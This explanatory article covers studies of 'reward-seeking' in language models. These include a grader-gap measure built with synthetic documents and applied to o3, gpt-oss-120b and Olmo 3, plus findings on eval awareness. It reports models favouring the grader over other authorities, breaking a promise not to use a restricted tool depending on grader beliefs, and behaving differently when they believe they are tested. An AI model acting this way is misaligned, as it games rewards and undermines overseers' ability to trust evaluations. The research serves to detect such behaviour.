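The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking*. Theirs is the test that vigji repeated on Olmo 3, in which synthetic documents set the grader's supposed preferences against another authority's. The second authority matters because a model told only that its grader prefers, say, list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) might conclude that users like them too. The researchers therefore train one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers list comprehensions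 and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops, and a second copy to believe the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of list comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy)

If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second uses them 40% of the time, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed near zero. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on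 what it believed the grader rewarded, but this belief had much less effect on an early version.

To check the measure, they applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a similar version of Kimi K2.5.

In December 2026, vigji reported not finding this effect in Olmo 3. That was a course project on a single model family, so it doesn't refute the result for o3. The amount or kind of reinforcement learning might explain the difference.

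More reinforcement learning did make Olmo remark more often that it was being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that had the same training data and differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The version with more training made such remarks about twice as often. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without trying to please the grader.

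If reward-seeking does develop, a clearer rubric won't fix it. A reward-seeking model might follow a new criterion only while it believes it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking during training, because ordinary evaluations can't distinguish a model that behaves well to satisfy its grader from one that would behave well anyway.
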